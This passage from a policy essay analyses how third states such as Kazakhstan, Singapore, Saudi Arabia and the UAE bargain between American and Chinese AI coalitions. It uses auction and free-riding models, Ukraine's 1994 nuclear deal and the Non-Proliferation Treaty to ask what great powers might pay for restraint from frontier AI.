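It is equally hard to show that competition from China improved the American offer. Firebird signed its framework agreements before Kazakhstan joined WAICO. American officials could have expected Kazakhstan to join, since China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, but they certainly also wanted Kazakh minerals. Alimzhanov (2026), in *Kazakhstan's Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment*, calls accession to Pax Silica an investment signal, which would help Kazakhstan even if nobody in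 Washington was considering a Chinese bid. Showing that Kazakhstan played the two powers against each other would require evidence like the Aswan records, in which officials changed an offer and gave the rival as their reason, and Kazakhstan's public record contains nothing comparable.

It fits hedging much better. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat quoted by Chan and Tang, says that "everyone is hedging" and that Kazakhstan does not want a binary choice. She also considers the country's position very precarious.

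### Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore

Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO but has not joined Pax Silica. It has nickel and copper, which the United States and China both want, and its large population attracts cloud companies from both countries. In 2024, Microsoft promised to invest $1.7 billion there, and China's Tencent announced plans to spend $500 million on data centres by 2030. Microsoft opened its Indonesian cloud region the following year. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, told reporters that the country should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system".

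Microsoft and Tencent had commercial reasons to enter a market of about 280 million people, and neither announced better terms in response to the other. Indonesia may well get lower prices because the companies compete for customers, but this is ordinary competition between firms, and Indonesia would benefit from it even if both were American.

Malaysia briefly looked like a stronger case of a state playing the two powers against each other. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced that the country would install AI servers with thousands of Huawei chips, but withdrew the remarks the next day. The US Commerce Department had warned a week earlier that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export rules. Malaysia had a great deal to lose, because its data centres depend on American chips. Two months later, it began requiring permits for the export of American AI chips, which helped Washington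 stop them from reaching China.

If the announcement was meant as leverage, it failed, because Malaysia gave up the servers and accepted more controls without any visible American concession. Malaysia later joined WAICO, which carries less risk because it involves no Huawei hardware. Malaysia also earns money by hosting Chinese companies' computing, and the American rules of November 2026 on overseas data centres threaten that business whether or not Malaysia agrees to them.

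Singapore, which makes around 10 per cent of the world's chips, began on the American side as a founding signatory of Pax Silica (Fortune, 2025). Its digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that it had received an invitation to WAICO and would consider it alongside Singapore's other partnerships. The government was still considering the invitation in late October 2026.

*新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, covers the arguments for and against Singapore joining a Chinese-led AI organization. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, wants AI systems to work across borders because incompatible standards would burden Singaporean companies. Miguel Alberto Gomez, a researcher in Singapore, thinks membership could give the country technology it can't develop itself and make it less dependent on the United States. Other analysts fear that joining would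 lead to American technology sanctions. Singapore could offer to decline the invitation in exchange for American concessions, but no public statement suggests that it has.

Southeast Asia has no common position. Singapore and the Philippines are the region's only members of Pax Silica, while Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar joined WAICO. The Philippines shows that a committed partner can still bargain. In May 2026, a Philippine official said that the United States had asked for American law and diplomatic immunity to apply in a planned industrial zone, and that Manila had refused. Jacob Helberg, the responsible American under secretary of state, denied seeking immunity. By the Philippine account, the government kept its own law in the zone without a rival Chinese bid, much as Keohane would have expected of a small ally.

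### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia can pay for its own AI industry, so it mainly wants Washington's permission to buy American chips. In May 2025, its sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, which announced a partnership with Nvidia for several hundred thousand chips over five years. Washington took until November to authorise a first batch of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips or their equivalent.

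In September 2026, Humain introduced a platform built on an open model from a Chinese company, while continuing to rely on Nvidia for chips. American officials can control hardware shipments, but they have much less control over which freely available models customers run on that hardware.

Some American officials had argued for the Gulf chip sales by saying that China would otherwise supply the region. That argument may have helped Saudi Arabia, and it is the closest thing to denial value in these deals. But the kingdom also had money, energy and a close relationship with President Trump, and any of these might have been enough on its own. The model gave the kingdom no obvious leverage, because the Chinese company had already made it available to everyone.

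| State | In use or installed | Signed, authorised or planned | Evidence that a rival's offer improved the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Two supercomputers with American chips; some Chinese technology | 100,000 Nvidia chips at Ekibastuz | None public |
| Indonesia | American and Chinese cloud services | Further data centres by companies from both countries | None beyond ordinary competition |
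| Malaysia | Many data centres with American chips | Huawei servers, announced and then disowned | None; American controls became tighter |
| Singapore | American cloud services and chip factories | A decision on WAICO | None public |
| Saudi Arabia | A platform built on a Chinese model | Several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years | Possible, since American officials feared Chinese supply |

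The largest numbers are in the middle column of the table, which lists the purchases that a holder can still delay or cancel. Until the chips arrive, these purchases give the holder more leverage over the third state than they give the third state over the holder.

### Washington's draft letter

The State Department has considered ending this kind of double membership. Martina reported on 14 August 2026 that the department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. States that also signed up to China's framework would lose their place in the American coalition.

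The drafters wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Without naming China, they described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". A US official told Martina that a country could hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative to promote a competing one.

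Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both groups, and its decision had alarmed officials in Washington. Many of the letter's other recipients had not yet decided whether to join WAICO, so excluding one country could deter several others.

Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out or whether officials would change it first. Chan and Tang's account of the two blocs in late October did not mention any country receiving it. By then, the State Department was saying publicly that trusted partners could not be "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advanced a competing vision. This test is softer than the one in the draft letter, because a state could hold a seat in WAICO and claim to do nothing substantive there.

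China's embassy in Washington objected to politicising trade and technology, and later said that major countries should not own AI. The Kazakh embassy did not comment on the draft. Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups on 22 October, according to RUSI, and its press was presenting this as an asset. Kemelova (2026) did so in November in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*. Pangestu made clear that Indonesia also wanted to work with both.

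The threat to exclude Kazakhstan from Pax Silica is less severe than it sounds, because membership guarantees few benefits. Losing American chip licences would be more serious. Martina does not report that officials planned to withhold them, but Kazakhstan can't ignore the possibility while its biggest data centre is waiting for Nvidia chips. Expelling Kazakhstan would also hurt the United States by making it easier for China to secure the minerals that American officials praised in June.

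### What G42 gave up and received

The Abu Dhabi company G42, which develops AI and runs data centres, had to make a similar choice earlier. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. G42 used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese technology companies. American officials and members of Congress feared that American technology could leak to China through it. In October 2023, the United States extended its licensing rules for advanced chips to the UAE.

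That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024, its investment arm had sold its Chinese holdings. In April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported.

There is no public record of a Chinese counter-offer that Microsoft had to beat, even though G42's real concession and the large payment that soon followed make it look as if a state-backed company sold its allegiance. Huawei could not supply chips as good as Nvidia's in comparable numbers. American fears about China probably made US officials keener on the investment, while G42's need for American chips made it more willing to accept their conditions.

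Siding with the United States did not secure the UAE's access to American chips. In January 2025, nine months after Microsoft invested in the Emirati company G42, the AI Diffusion Rule placed the UAE among the countries that would face caps on chips. The UAE could no longer threaten very convincingly to use G42's Chinese equipment instead, because the company had removed it.

The UAE's position improved under Trump. In March 2025, it promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In May, the two governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November, Washington authorised chips for G42 on the same scale as for Humain. This suggests that choosing a side does not end a state's leverage altogether. The UAE still had money and electricity, and American officials still feared that refusing it would benefit China.

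The UAE as a whole did not give up its Chinese ties either. In March 2026, the Carnegie Endowment still counted it among traditional American allies that were increasingly working with China on AI. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that the UAE wanted "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). He added that the United States needed to spread its technology around the world to keep its position.

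G42 now offers more assurances. Around the June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, it proposed to continuously provide verifiable information on the location and users of the American chips in its data centres, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. This may serve G42 better than threatening to buy Chinese technology, because a supplier worried about leaks will value inspection more than a threat that confirms its suspicions.

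### How a forced choice changes the price

The earlier bidding example shows the effect exclusivity can have. Power A would pay up to 16 for the state's allegiance and Power B up to 12, and siding with either costs the state 2. Suppose the state starts by selling something to A for 6 and something to B for 5, and each sale costs it 2. It gains 7 from each round of contracts.

A now demands exclusivity. If B bids its full 12 to keep the state, A has to pay slightly more, and the state gains 10 in that round. The state then removes B's equipment, which would cost 10 to reinstall. At renewal, B can bid 12 again, but after paying 10 to switch and 2 for siding with B, the state would gain nothing. A can therefore renew for about 2. Over the two rounds the state gains 10, whereas it would have gained 14 by continuing to sell to both.

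A state that foresees this should ask for the later value in advance. B knows that if it wins now, it can also renew for 2. The second round is worth another 10 to B, because B would gain 8, avoid losing 4 and pay 2. B will therefore bid up to 22 at the start, A has to pay slightly more, and the state gains 20 in all.

The state could also end up with much less. If B refuses to improve on its original 5, the state's only alternative to A's exclusive deal is to keep only B and gain 3. A can then win by paying 5, less than it paid before demanding exclusivity.

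| What happens | First-round payment | Second-round payment | State's gain over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State sells to both | 6 from A, 5 from B | 6 from A, 5 from B | 14 |
| A demands exclusivity and B bids for one round | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| A demands exclusivity and B bids for both rounds | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| A demands exclusivity and B keeps its offer at 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A demand to choose thus strengthens a third state's bargaining position only if the other rival responds with a better offer. So far, China has responded to the draft letter with statements. It may see no need to offer more, since it asks no state to leave Pax Silica and loses little if members treat WAICO as a second option.

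If Kazakhstan sided permanently with the United States, it would find it hard to get the benefits in advance, because chips arrive over several years and the United States can change the licence rules at any time. It could insist that chips, power equipment and training arrive before it leaves WAICO, or it could leave in stages. It could also give up its WAICO seat but keep its Chinese network equipment, which would make it easier to return later. American officials would presumably notice and might ask it to remove the equipment too, as they did with G42.

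### Arguments for and against making states choose

The American case is strongest on sensitive technology. A country with close technical ties to both sides could let Chinese companies use restricted chips, or pass on what its engineers learn. American officials also want members to coordinate export controls and develop mineral supplies outside China, which is hard to plan with a government that may also be discussing its plans with Beijing. China used its control of critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs in 2025, which makes a dependable supplier more valuable.

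Exclusivity would also stop third states from collecting benefits from both sides without committing to anything. Martina describes a broader aim of denying China resources in the race to build the most advanced AI. If a third state's minerals or data centres help whoever gets them, Washington can justify paying or pressing that state to keep them from China.

But membership of WAICO is a poor measure of these risks, because a country could leak chips without joining, or could join and merely attend a few meetings on standards. Export licences can address the risks more directly by requiring inspections and restricting who uses the chips. The United States already has these powers and used them in Malaysia and the UAE without asking either country to renounce an organisation.

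The demand could also push away states that want American technology. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) described attempts to force a binary choice more than a year before the letter. Some governments may respond by building up domestic or Chinese alternatives so that Washington has less power over them in future. Even close allies will keep using Chinese models where they are cheap. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told Chan and Tang that Japan would not reject them for lower-risk uses. A rule that covers memberships but not models would be easy to state, but it would do little about the Chinese technology that spreads most easily.

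Washington also has a credibility problem because it is asking states to give up Chinese options in return for an American offer that is non-binding and has changed repeatedly. European governments joined Pax Silica and still faced restrictions on frontier models. A state may reasonably want a firmer promise before it gives up its Chinese alternative, especially if it can't rebuild it later.

### How much power "swing countries" have

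Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls states between the two blocs "swing countries". He argues that they have power because Beijing is still building a coalition and has to court them, while Washington already has a large network of allies.

That is plausible for a few states. Kazakhstan has minerals and electricity, and American officials' alarm at its second membership suggests that they value keeping it. But the first known American response was a threat to exclude it, and no better offer has become public. China can't easily offset that threat while Kazakhstan's plans depend on Nvidia chips.

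Most other countries have less bargaining power. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that even Britain and Germany, which have no powerful frontier models of their own, depend on policymakers in Washington and Beijing for access to advanced AI. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubts that most countries will have a good option. A government that the United States and China both want as a customer, but that neither greatly fears losing, can still shop around for cheap models and cloud services. Neither is likely to offer it much for choosing a side.

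## Selling restraint compared with selling allegiance

Buying a state's restraint differs from buying its allegiance in who benefits. The argument that the United States and China should be willing to pay third states to stay out of frontier AI, and that competition between them should push up the price, treats the two as the same kind of good. It relies on examples of competition for allegiance. During the Cold War, both superpowers paid for influence in Cairo, New Delhi and Kabul, and more recently the United States has tended to give more aid where China does.

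If Kazakhstan committed to American technology, China would lose a customer and perhaps a supplier of minerals. If Japan promised not to train frontier models, the United States and China would each have one fewer competitor to watch, and each would benefit even if the other had paid. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence should care even less about who pays, because the danger would be much the same wherever it was built. Scher and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which developers worry about this danger but race anyway. Governments that had to share the cost of a halt could face the same problem.

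### Who pays when both holders benefit

In an example with invented numbers, holders A and B each gain 5 if a third state abstains from frontier AI, and abstaining costs the state 6. Neither holder will pay more than 5, so neither can buy the state's restraint alone. Together they gain 10, so a joint offer between 6 and 10 would succeed. If each pays 4, the state comes out 2 ahead and each holder 1 ahead.

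The hard part is agreeing on the shares. If A expects B to contribute 5, A needs to add only a little over 1. B can reason the same way about A, so their offers may never add up to 6. Each is tempted to free ride, or enjoy a benefit that someone else pays for.

Free riding can also stop a purchase that one power could afford alone. Suppose abstaining costs the state only 4. A would gain 1 by paying that amount, but 5 if B paid instead. In the earlier bidding example, a second interested power raised the price of allegiance from as little as 2 to 12, but here it gives the first power a reason not to pay.

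A single buyer may also delay paying. Harstad (2016), in *The market for conservation and other hostages*, models a forest owner who is tempted to cut down the trees and a buyer who would gain more from keeping them. The owner will leave the forest standing if a sale seems likely. But while the forest stands, the buyer already has what it wants and has no reason to pay. If the buyer never pays, the owner starts cutting. The owner therefore sometimes destroys a forest that both sides would have done better to preserve. In the working-paper version, Harstad also finds that cutting increases when several buyers are interested.

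A third state that held off from frontier AI in the hope of being paid would be in the forest owner's position. To get the holders' attention, it might have to order chips and hire engineers, and some governments could start AI programmes mainly to be paid for stopping them. Harstad finds that renting conservation works better than buying it when the owner has a lot to gain from cutting and the forest would be expensive for the buyer to protect. A holder cannot easily police another country's data centres, so it might likewise prefer to pay for restraint year by year.

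The form of payment could bring back some competition. Suppose the holders pay in cloud services and technical support that tie the state to whoever provides them. The provider gains 4 from this tie, and the other holder loses 4. A gains 5 from the state's restraint in either case, so its total gain is 9, before paying for the services, if it provides them and 1 if B does. A will therefore bid up to 8 to be the provider, and so will B, so the price rises to about 8.

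All of this competition is over allegiance. Each holder gains 5 from restraint whoever pays for it, so that gain doesn't affect how far it will outbid the other. A state that wants the holders to compete should therefore ask for something that gives the provider influence, though it will then depend more on that provider.

### Threatening to host a rival's project

Now suppose the state has no frontier developer of its own but has the land and cheap electricity to host a frontier project for either holder. The site is worth 4 to A and 3 to B. A would lose 9 if B got it, and B would lose 7 if A got it. The state tells both that it will leave the site empty if they both pay. If one refuses, the other gets the site.

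A will pay up to 9 to keep B out, and B will pay up to 7 to keep A out, so the state can collect almost 16 by hosting neither. A sale to either one would bring in less. A would pay at most 13 (4 for using the site and 9 for keeping B out), and B would then have no reason to pay anything. B would pay at most 10.

This threat removes the free riding. In the first illustration, a holder that refused to pay could still benefit if the other paid. Here, if a holder refuses, its rival gets the site, so each pays for its own protection.

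Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out the general rule. They consider a seller with one object and several buyers, each of whom suffers if a rival gets it. Let *πᵢ* be buyer *i*'s own gain from the object, and let *αᵢⱼ* be the harm to buyer *j* if *i* gets it. Each buyer also has a worst fear, *αⁱ*, which is the most harm it could suffer from a rival's purchase. Ignoring tiny sums that break ties, the most the seller can earn is

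*R* = Σᵢ *αⁱ* + max{0, maxᵢ (*πᵢ* − Σⱼ *αᵢⱼ*)}

The first term adds up the most each buyer could lose if another buyer got the object. The second is above zero only if some buyer would gain more from the object than the others would lose. If no buyer would, the seller does best by keeping the object and charging each buyer the most it could lose. In the example, A would gain 4 from the site, less than the 7 B would lose, and B would gain 3, less than the 9 A would lose. The state therefore keeps the site and collects 9 from A and 7 from B.

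The holders would do better if both refused to pay, since the site would then stay empty at no cost to them. But if B refuses, A can make a small gain by getting the site for just under 4, and B has the same incentive if A refuses. Jehiel and colleagues show that such a boycott is unstable if the buyers can't pay each other. If they can, they can usually find a collusive agreement that leaves them all better off. Jehiel and colleagues thought some collusion between the United States and Russia over Ukraine's weapons was likely.

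The seller also has to convince the buyers that it will keep its word. After collecting 16, the state could still sell the site to A, and B would have paid for nothing. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit itself, and note that Ukraine did so by destroying weapons. An empty site with a power line can still be used, so the buyers would probably insist on inspections and pay in instalments.

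The example also assumes that the state gains nothing from hosting except the holders' money. If the project brought jobs and taxes worth more than 3, the state would do better to sell the site to A for 13.

A real government would have to guess what each holder fears. Jehiel and colleagues work through a case with two buyers, in which each buyer's gain from the object and the harm it would do to the other are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each buyer knows its own two figures, but the seller knows only the range. The seller does best by charging both buyers at least 3/8 and selling only to a buyer whose gain is above 3/4. This earns 1.11 on average, compared with about 0.42 if neither purchase did any harm. However, a buyer who gains 0.8 could get the object even if this harms the other buyer by 0.9. A third state following these rules could host a project that did more harm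 than good to the two holders combined.

### Ukraine's bargain of 1994

Jehiel and colleagues begin their paper with Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. It also had around 2,500 shorter-range tactical warheads, which went to Russia in the first half of 1992. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011) gives a detailed account of the negotiations over the strategic warheads.

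Washington and Moscow both wanted Russia to be the only nuclear power left in the former Soviet Union. Ukraine had already promised to become a non-nuclear state, but it wanted security assurances, payment for the uranium in the warheads and help paying to dismantle the missiles.

At first, Washington left most of the negotiating to Russia. The Russian and Ukrainian presidents announced a deal at Massandra, in Crimea, in September 1993, but it collapsed almost immediately. American officials then became more involved, and the three presidents signed an agreement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. In December, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, which contained the security promises.

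| From | What Ukraine was to receive | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least $175 million for dismantling weapons | Washington had committed almost $400 million by April 1996 |
| United States | About $350 million in economic aid in 1994 | Ukraine became one of the largest recipients of American aid |
| Russia | Reactor fuel equivalent to the uranium in the strategic warheads | Fuel arrived as the warheads left |
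| Russia | A debt write-off for the tactical warheads | The governments settled a last-minute dispute over it in May 1996 |
| United States, Russia and Britain | Assurances about Ukraine's borders and security | Russia broke its promises in 2014 and 2022 |

The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) gives the $175 million minimum. By March, Washington had committed $177 million for dismantling and intended to add $175 million more, according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. The later total comes from *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*. Pifer estimates the Russian write-off at $400 million to $520 million, while Jehiel and colleagues put it at about $900 million.

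The United States helped Russia pay Ukraine rather than bidding against Russia. Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of money to produce the fuel, so the United States advanced $60 million that it would otherwise have paid later for Russian uranium. Strobe Talbott, an American negotiator, suggested the debt write-off and pointed out that Russia had little chance of collecting the money. Ukraine got better terms because a second interested power pressed Russia and advanced it money, which is closer to the joint offer in the first illustration than to a bidding war.

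Ukraine collected from both powers without selling its arsenal to anyone, as Jehiel and colleagues' model predicts. Jehiel and colleagues mention Middle Eastern countries as possible buyers of weapons or nuclear material, but in Pifer's account the main worry was that Ukraine would keep its arsenal.

That threat was weaker than it looked. Soon after independence, Ukrainian officials and missile commanders had privately considered keeping some of the weapons. They concluded that doing so would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, and that many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service life by the late 1990s. The government did not publicise this review, perhaps, Pifer suggests, to protect its bargaining position.

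Ukraine's parliament made the threat more believable. In November 1993, it approved the START I strategic arms treaty, but on terms that would have eliminated only 42 per cent of the warheads. It also demanded security guarantees and compensation. It's hard to know how much this increased what Ukraine received, because negotiators had already worked out most of the final deal.

The two powers also put pressure on Ukraine. When President Leonid Kravchuk had second thoughts two days before the signing, President Bill Clinton warned that backing out could seriously damage relations with the United States. An expert quoted by The Kyiv Independent said that Ukraine would have had to keep the weapons "against everybody else's will". When both powers want the same restraint, they can combine their threats as well as their payments.

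### What the assurances were worth

The agreement scheduled warheads and fuel to move at the same time, and despite some delays both sides largely kept to it. Either could have stopped if the other cheated. The security promises had no such protection, because Ukraine had to give up its weapons first and rely on the promises afterwards.

American officials deliberately kept these promises weak. They wanted a document that was not legally binding, so that it would not need Senate approval. They offered "assurances" and avoided "guarantees", the stronger term they used for commitments to NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian have only one word for both, so the American delegation stated in the negotiating record that it meant "assurances".

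Most of the promises repeated existing commitments to respect borders and avoid force or economic coercion. If someone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the signatories would seek action from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. They did not promise to defend Ukraine themselves.

Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* observed that Ukraine had not invoked the memorandum even when Russia imposed trade sanctions in 2013. Russia annexed Crimea the following year and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) concludes that the promises were ineffective and that the other signatories did too little to stop Russia. Ukraine did gain closer relations with the United States and NATO, which Pifer thinks it could hardly have had if it had kept the weapons.

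A third state that gave up frontier AI in return for a security promise could find that promise even harder to rely on. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The difficulties they identify also apply to promises made to third states. A state's behaviour today is a poor guide to how it would act once AI had made it far stronger, and penalties that deter it now might then seem trivial. Its leaders and their aims could also change, as they did in Russia, where Vladimir Putin broke the promises to Ukraine that Boris Yeltsin had signed.

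### When only one holder wants restraint, or neither does

So far, both powers have wanted the state to abstain, but even with Ukraine they might not have. Some officials in President George H. W. Bush's administration thought a Ukrainian nuclear force would be useful protection against Russia. Secretary of State James Baker disagreed, and nobody in the government challenged him. If the United States had supported keeping the weapons, Ukraine could have demanded more from Moscow or refused to give them up.

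Suppose a state loses 6 by abstaining from building frontier AI, and A gains 8. If B is indifferent, the price will be between 6 and 8, as in any bargain with a single buyer. If B prefers that the state build and offers it 1 to do so, the state needs at least 7 to abstain. If B offers 3, the state needs at least 9, which is more than A will pay, so there is no deal. The case where B makes an offer is most like the Aswan Dam, because one power's offer directly increases what the other has to pay. But that offer can also raise the price so much that the state never agrees to restraint.

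| What the holders want | Effect on the price of restraint |
|---|---|
| Both want it, and the state could only build frontier AI alone | Their combined gain sets the upper limit, but each may wait for the other to pay |
| Both want it, and the state could host a project for either | The price can reach the sum of what each fears from the other's project |
| One wants it and the other is indifferent | The price lies between the state's cost and that holder's gain |
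| One wants it and the other would help the state build | The price rises, or there is no deal |
| Neither wants it | Nobody pays, though the state can still sell its allegiance |

The last row is closest to the situation in late 2026. The holders' talks in September concerned their own conduct, including a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). At the same time, Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A government trying to spread its models abroad is unlikely to pay the recipients to abstain from AI, though it could still want them to stop short of the frontier.

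Research on possible treaties often assumes that this will change. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the parties would see the risk from AI as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. It also warns that their incentives could depend heavily on the gap between the leading state and the next one. American models are currently about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if both countries feared the technology, the one behind might see some advantage in letting a friendly third state continue developing it.

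### Which states have a believable threat

A state's threat to build or host frontier AI depends on money, electricity, engineers and chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 AI chips as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026. Such a cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs about 130 to 180 megawatts. The data centre that Kazakhstan plans at Ekibastuz would be about this size. France, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the UAE could afford a cluster like this.

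Staying at the frontier is harder than replicating older models. The research group Epoch AI found that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model had grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. By contrast, *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than ten million to replicate in 2026. A determined government can therefore build an older model, but the holders of frontier models may not pay much to prevent that.

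The United States and China might pay more for restraint if their agreement set a low limit, because more governments could credibly threaten to break it. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose starts so far below the frontier that many countries could make that threat, even though few could compete with the best American models.

Few countries have engineers who have trained large models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats France and Canada as borderline cases, because France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train and release their own general-purpose models. Both use less computation than frontier developers. Britain has many leading researchers, but its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

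The weakest point in most of these threats is the need for chips. If France threatened to build a frontier model, the United States could refuse to license the chips instead of paying France to stop, and this would work unless China was willing and able to supply them. China could then free ride on American export controls, which would protect it from a French competitor without it having to pay France. Both countries would therefore offer France less.

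Hosts such as the UAE can instead threaten to give a site to the rival power. They could plausibly give a large one to an American company, but a Chinese frontier project would be much harder to arrange because of China's shortage of advanced chips and the American rules on overseas data centres. Washington therefore has less to fear from this threat than Beijing does.

The auction model implies that China should be the one offering the UAE money to stay neutral. No such offer has become public, even though the UAE plans a 5-gigawatt campus with American chips. China may expect the companies to build elsewhere if the UAE turns them away. The model assumes that the seller has the only object of its kind, but the UAE's threat to host a data centre is much weaker if the companies could use a site in Texas or Saudi Arabia instead.

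Some third states may gain bargaining power over time. Ukraine had good reason to settle in 1994 because its arsenal was losing value as its missiles aged. By contrast, falling AI training costs will let more countries threaten to cross a fixed limit. For now, France and a handful of other rich states that already have chips can make the most believable threats, and even they would need several years and continued supplies to reach the frontier.

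### What other states could sell

States without a believable threat can offer other things, and competition between the United States and China will affect what these states receive for some offers more than for others. An exclusive contract for minerals or a data centre site works like allegiance, because one power gets what the other loses. Both may bid for it if they have few alternatives. A promise to exclude only Chinese projects would also be closer to allegiance than to restraint, whatever it was called.

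A third state that let inspectors into its data centres would help both the United States and China check that nobody was cheating. If the inspectors shared their findings with both, each would prefer the other to pay. The state could reasonably ask for a joint fee before each year's inspections, so that it could refuse entry if they did not pay.

Suppliers have more to withhold. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that states have more influence when they specialise than when they try to build every part of an AI industry. Liu's examples include the Netherlands, where ASML makes lithography machines, and Germany and South Korea, which purify about 69 per cent of China's silicon. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 per cent to 8 per cent in ten years. These governments could all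 help enforce a halt, which would benefit both the United States and China.

Using this kind of leverage can weaken it. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers. A holder facing a similar threat might prefer to spend its money on replacing the supplier.

A vote at the United Nations or a signature on a treaty is easier to provide. Small states could ask for aid or cheap access to models in return, as they have for other votes. A vote between rival American and Chinese proposals could attract offers from both countries. If both supported the same restraint treaty, each signature would help them both by making the treaty more legitimate, but neither would need to outbid the other for it.

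## How the superpowers paid for nuclear abstention

The United States and the Soviet Union competed for influence in countries such as Egypt and India during the 1950s. By the late 1960s, both were also asking these countries to promise never to build nuclear weapons. No other pair of rivals has sought restraint from so many states at once. Most states made the promise in return for little. The superpowers gave some of their own allies extra rewards or threatened them, and they failed to persuade India, which had asked both for protection.

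### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The superpowers negotiated the treaty mainly in an eighteen-member disarmament committee in Geneva. Five members came from the Western alliance, although France left its seat empty, and five from the Soviet bloc. The other eight counted as non-aligned: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. In September 1965, these eight said jointly that if other states gave up nuclear weapons, the nuclear powers should halt their arms race and start reducing their own stocks.

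At first, Washington and Moscow had different drafts of the treaty. In February 1966, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, offered to add a ban on nuclear attacks against any member that had no nuclear weapons on its territory. Several non-aligned governments liked this. The United States opposed it because it would not have covered allies such as West Germany, where American weapons were stationed. In August 1967, the superpowers presented identical drafts without Kosygin's ban. The eight could no longer use one draft to improve the other, but they could still threaten to stay out of the treaty, and both superpowers wanted as many members as possible.

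The non-nuclear states got some changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The August drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, so Mexico proposed a binding article with a list of disarmament measures. The superpowers accepted the article without the list. Mexico also wanted to require countries with advanced nuclear industries to help the others, and Sweden pressed for regular reviews.

| What non-aligned members wanted | What they obtained |
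|---|---|
| Nuclear disarmament | Article VI: all members must negotiate in good faith, with no deadline |
| Peaceful nuclear technology | Article IV: a right to use it, and a duty on members to help with equipment and information |
| Nuclear explosives for mining and canals | Article V: access to the benefits at low cost, but no right to own the devices |
| Protection from nuclear attack | Nothing in the treaty, and a weak Security Council resolution beside it |
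| A check on whether the nuclear powers kept their word | Article VIII: a review after five years, and more if members wanted them |

In return, members without nuclear weapons had to promise not to make or acquire them and to accept international inspections of their nuclear material. The treaty recognised only five nuclear powers and, according to *The Nuclear Club*, set 1 January 1967 as the cutoff for joining them.

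The superpowers gave up little by making these concessions. The United States had been offering reactors to other countries since 1953 under its Atoms for Peace programme, and the Soviet Union had soon started its own version. Keeping the disarmament promise would have been a major sacrifice, but the two arsenals together continued to grow until the mid-1980s. Five of the eight non-aligned members signed in 1968 anyway. Burma and Brazil joined in the 1990s, and India has never joined.

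### A treaty for most, and private deals for some

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why the superpowers combined a general treaty with private bribes and threats. A treaty offers every state the same terms, so one generous enough to satisfy the most reluctant state would give all the others more than they need. Separate deals can give each state only what it needs, but the superpowers have to negotiate each one. The most efficient method is therefore a modest treaty for states that give up little by joining, with private deals for those that need more. The superpowers leave out the states that would demand too much and punish them for staying out.

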